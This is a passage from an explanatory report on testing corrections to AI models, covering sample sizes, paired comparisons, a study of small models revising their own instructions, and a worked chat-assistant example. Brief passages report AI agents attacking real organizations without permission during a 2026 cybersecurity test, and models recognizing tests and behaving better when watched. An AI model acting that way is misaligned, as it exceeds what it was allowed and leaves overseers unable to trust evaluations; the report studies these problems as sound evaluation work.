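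WILDS and similar benchmarks supply ready-made splits that are well suited to comparing correction methods. On the WILDS task that uses internet comments, a standard model had 92.2% average accuracy but 56.0% worst-group accuracy. WILDS leaves out datasets on which the shift caused no large drop, so it can't show how often shifts do harm. Some of its test sets also contain very few sources. The tumor task has a single test hospital, and a method tuned repeatedly against that hospital may do worse at others. A developer correcting a particular product needs test data from the places where people will use it.

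### How many items a test needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For two models tested on separate random samples, the number of items per model for 80% power at the 5% significance level is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, the squared difference is 0.0025, and n is about 685. If the fall occurs in a regime that makes up 5% of traffic, a random sample must contain about 13,700 items to include 685 from that regime. Collecting 685 items directly from the regime takes far less work, and testers can still calculate the overall average by giving the regime a weight of 5%.

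Comparing models with lower violation rates requires larger samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

#### What pairing saves

Running both versions on the *same* items removes most of the variation in difficulty. If u is the share of items on which one version is right and the other wrong, the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

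For the same fall of 5 points:

| Items broken | Items repaired | u | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | about 150 |
| 7% | 2% | 9% | about 275 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 22% | about 685 |

The last row shows the case where the two versions' answers are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the number of items each model must answer. The middle row is more typical because a correction usually leaves most answers unchanged. It requires 275 items in total, compared with 1,370 for two separate samples. Getting 275 items from the regime with 5% of traffic would take a random sample of about 5,500.

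*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for language models that also accounts for several sampled answers per question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that averaging repeated answers as well as pairing can cut the smallest detectable difference to between a quarter and a half of what it is with pairing alone. The repeats take more computing time but require no new questions, though they can't make up for having too few questions.

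Reworded questions don't count as new ones. Kaplan's test of self-interest had 180 prompts, made up of six paraphrases of each of 30 questions. Correlation between the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so the analysis resampled whole questions rather than individual prompts.

#### What many regimes cost

Testing 20 unchanged regimes at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and require significance at the 0.25% level. Each regime then needs about 525 items instead of 275, for a total of about 10,500. Developers can reduce that number by naming in advance the few regimes where damage is most likely or most serious and treating tests of the rest as exploratory. Published comparisons often skip such corrections. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistical tool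 for model evaluations, re-analyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

A non-significant result also doesn't prove that there was no harm. Testers who claim a regime is unharmed should give the range of changes the data allow. Kaplan could rule out that 75% harmful data moved the reasoning model by more than about 3 points on the self-interest questions, but some of the other null results could not rule out a shift of 5 points.

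### Matched feedback in practice

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) combines several of these designs. Two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, revised their own written instructions after seeing a question they had failed and its correct answer. No weights changed and no person gave feedback, so the results are weak evidence about human corrections, though the procedure would work just as well for testing them.

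The questions came from six categories of reasoning problem, such as arithmetic and dates. The failures came from one set of 180 questions, a second set of 180 was used to choose among revisions in some experiments, and 240 held-out questions were used to measure the outcome. Each model started with either clean instructions or instructions containing a planted error, a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. This rule cut Qwen's arithmetic accuracy from 90% to 10%.

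For each failed question, called the target, the model received one of three failures as feedback: the target itself, another failure from the same category, or a failure from a different category. The same-category failure is the matched control. If it repairs the target as often as showing the target does, the model didn't need to see the target. The model could rewrite all of its instructions or just one section, and every comparison used the same random seed.

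Rong He wrote down three hypotheses before collecting the data:

- Showing the target repairs it more often than showing the matched failure does.
- Editing one section breaks fewer right answers than rewriting everything does.
- The value of relevant feedback for held-out accuracy depends on how much the model may edit.

The plan also specified the analysis and a rule for setting the sample size from a pilot. The table shows Qwen's results, averaged over both starting points. "Broken" is the breakage rate on the held-out questions, and "net" is the change in held-out accuracy in percentage points.

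| Failure shown | Full rewrite: target repaired | Broken | Net | One section: target repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 60% | 6.4% | +1.3 | 69% | 5.9% | +1.8 |
| Same category | 47% | 6.0% | +1.4 | 41% | 5.4% | +1.6 |
| Other category | 26% | 5.9% | +1.0 | 31% | 5.5% | +1.9 |

The first hypothesis held for Qwen, with a 20-point advantage over the matched failure. Phi-4-mini's 7-point advantage was not significant. But the choice of feedback changed Qwen's held-out accuracy by less than half a point, so testing only whether the revisions fixed the reported failure would have shown a large benefit that hardly existed on held-out cases.

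In the test of the second hypothesis, editing one section reduced Qwen's breakage by a statistically significant 0.6 points. But changing only the white space in the instructions moved Qwen's held-out accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 points, so Rong He is right to call the result tentative. For Phi-4-mini, editing one section broke more answers. Neither model's results supported the third hypothesis.

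An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why it is important to read the answers that a revision breaks. When Qwen revised clean instructions, it fixed 28% of its wrong answers and broke 31% of its right ones. Because it had started with 143 right answers and 37 wrong ones, its accuracy fell by 19 points. More than half of the broken answers failed because of their format. Some hit the length limit and others left out the required answer line, often because the revision had rewritten the sentence that controlled both. A more lenient grader and a longer limit cut the loss to about 10 points. In the later experiment, the model could not change the format rules.

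The study still has two weaknesses. Each version of the plan has a dated fingerprint, but these records were kept by Rong He rather than by an independent registry. One of the nine amendments was also made after the data came in, to fix an error that had given some revisions feedback from the wrong starting point. The more important weakness here is that the held-out questions came from the same six categories as the failures, so the study measures breakage only in-distribution. Measuring it out-of-distribution would require further test sets.

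### When the test measures something else

A test set can resemble the correction data so closely that it measures memory. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on near-copies of a blackmail test passed the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. Reworded questions and answers from the same AI generator are harder to spot than exact copies, which are easy to find. The mathematics data that Chang and colleagues used contain several versions of many questions, so they kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. Human feedback can similarly be split by customer, conversation or annotator. A few test items that other people write after the correction is finished provide a further check.

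A model may also recognize that it is being tested and act differently. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters off, AI agents acted against real people and organizations without permission. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Such an incident is hard to interpret if the model could have thought the targets were simulated. A model may also behave better in a test than elsewhere. Kaplan cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed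 to recognize the evaluation.

Kaplan looked for the same problem. Two AI judges rated the test prompts 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. But across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to the more test-like ones changed no less after harmful training. This is only weak reassurance, because nearly all the prompts looked like tests, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Real conversations sampled after release are less likely to look like tests, but by then users have already encountered the failures.

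### One correction, line by line

Suppose a gas supplier's chat assistant often answers reports of a gas leak by offering to book an engineer. Safety staff rewrite 2,000 of these answers so that they begin by telling the customer to leave the building and call the emergency line. All 2,000 come from English web chats. The supplier fine-tunes the assistant on them and keeps the final checkpoint because it scores highest on ID validation data. Staff then grade the test answers without knowing which version wrote each one. Accuracies are in percent, and the last two columns count items whose result changed between "before" and "after".

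| Line | Test | Items | Before | Halfway | After | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leak reports, English web chat (ID) | 500 | 70.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 126 | 6 |
| 2 | Leak reports, phone transcripts (OOD) | 500 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 96 | 16 |
| 3 | Leak reports in Spanish (OOD) | 500 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | Reports of a smell of "gas" | 300 | 69.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 78 | 3 |
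| 5 | The same reports, with "rotten eggs" for "gas" | 300 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 24 | 15 |
| 6 | Gas bills and meter readings (near scope) | 500 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 5 | 65 |
| 7 | Electricity and moving house (unrelated) | 500 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 90.6 | 12 | 14 |
| 8 | Line 7 with the old model run twice | 500 | 91.0 | – | 90.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | Average over actual traffic | – | 87.4 | 89.7 | 89.1 | – | – |

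Line 1 shows that the correction worked on the kind of message staff had reviewed. It fixed 84% of the errors and made under 2% of the correct answers wrong. Line 2 shows that much of the benefit carried over to people who phone.

Hardly any of the improvement carries over to line 3. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −2 to +4 points, so accuracy for Spanish speakers may have risen or fallen slightly, but it did not rise by anything close to the 24 points on line 1. The gap between English chats and Spanish messages widened from 4 points to 27, although measured Spanish accuracy did not fall.

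Lines 4 and 5 help explain where the correction stops working. Accuracy rises by 25 points when the customer writes "gas" but by only 3 when the same customer writes "rotten eggs", so 22 points of the gain depend on one word. The same reliance on that word explains line 6, where the model now often tells people asking about a gas bill to leave the building. This is the largest fall in the table, but worst-group accuracy would not reveal it, because the worst regime is still Spanish, which rose from 66% to 67%.

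Line 7 looks like slight damage until line 8, where the old model differs from itself by just as much.

Line 9 weights English chats about leaks at 10% of traffic, phone reports at 5%, Spanish reports at 2%, bills and meter readings at 10%, and everything else at 73%. Lines 4 and 5 have no weight because testers wrote those messages. The halfway checkpoint has a higher average than the final one, but the final one does better on line 1. Out of 1,000 messages, the old assistant mishandles about 53 leak reports, the halfway checkpoint 28 and the final checkpoint 21. For bills and meter readings, they mishandle about 8, 11 and 20. Compared with the halfway checkpoint, the final one mishandles 7 fewer leak reports but 9 more messages about bills and meter readings. The supplier could reasonably prefer the final checkpoint despite its lower average, because a missed leak can kill someone.

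It would do better to add Spanish reports, descriptions without the word "gas" and ordinary billing questions to the correction data, then train again. The next version will need new test items, because the results in this table will have influenced how it was trained.
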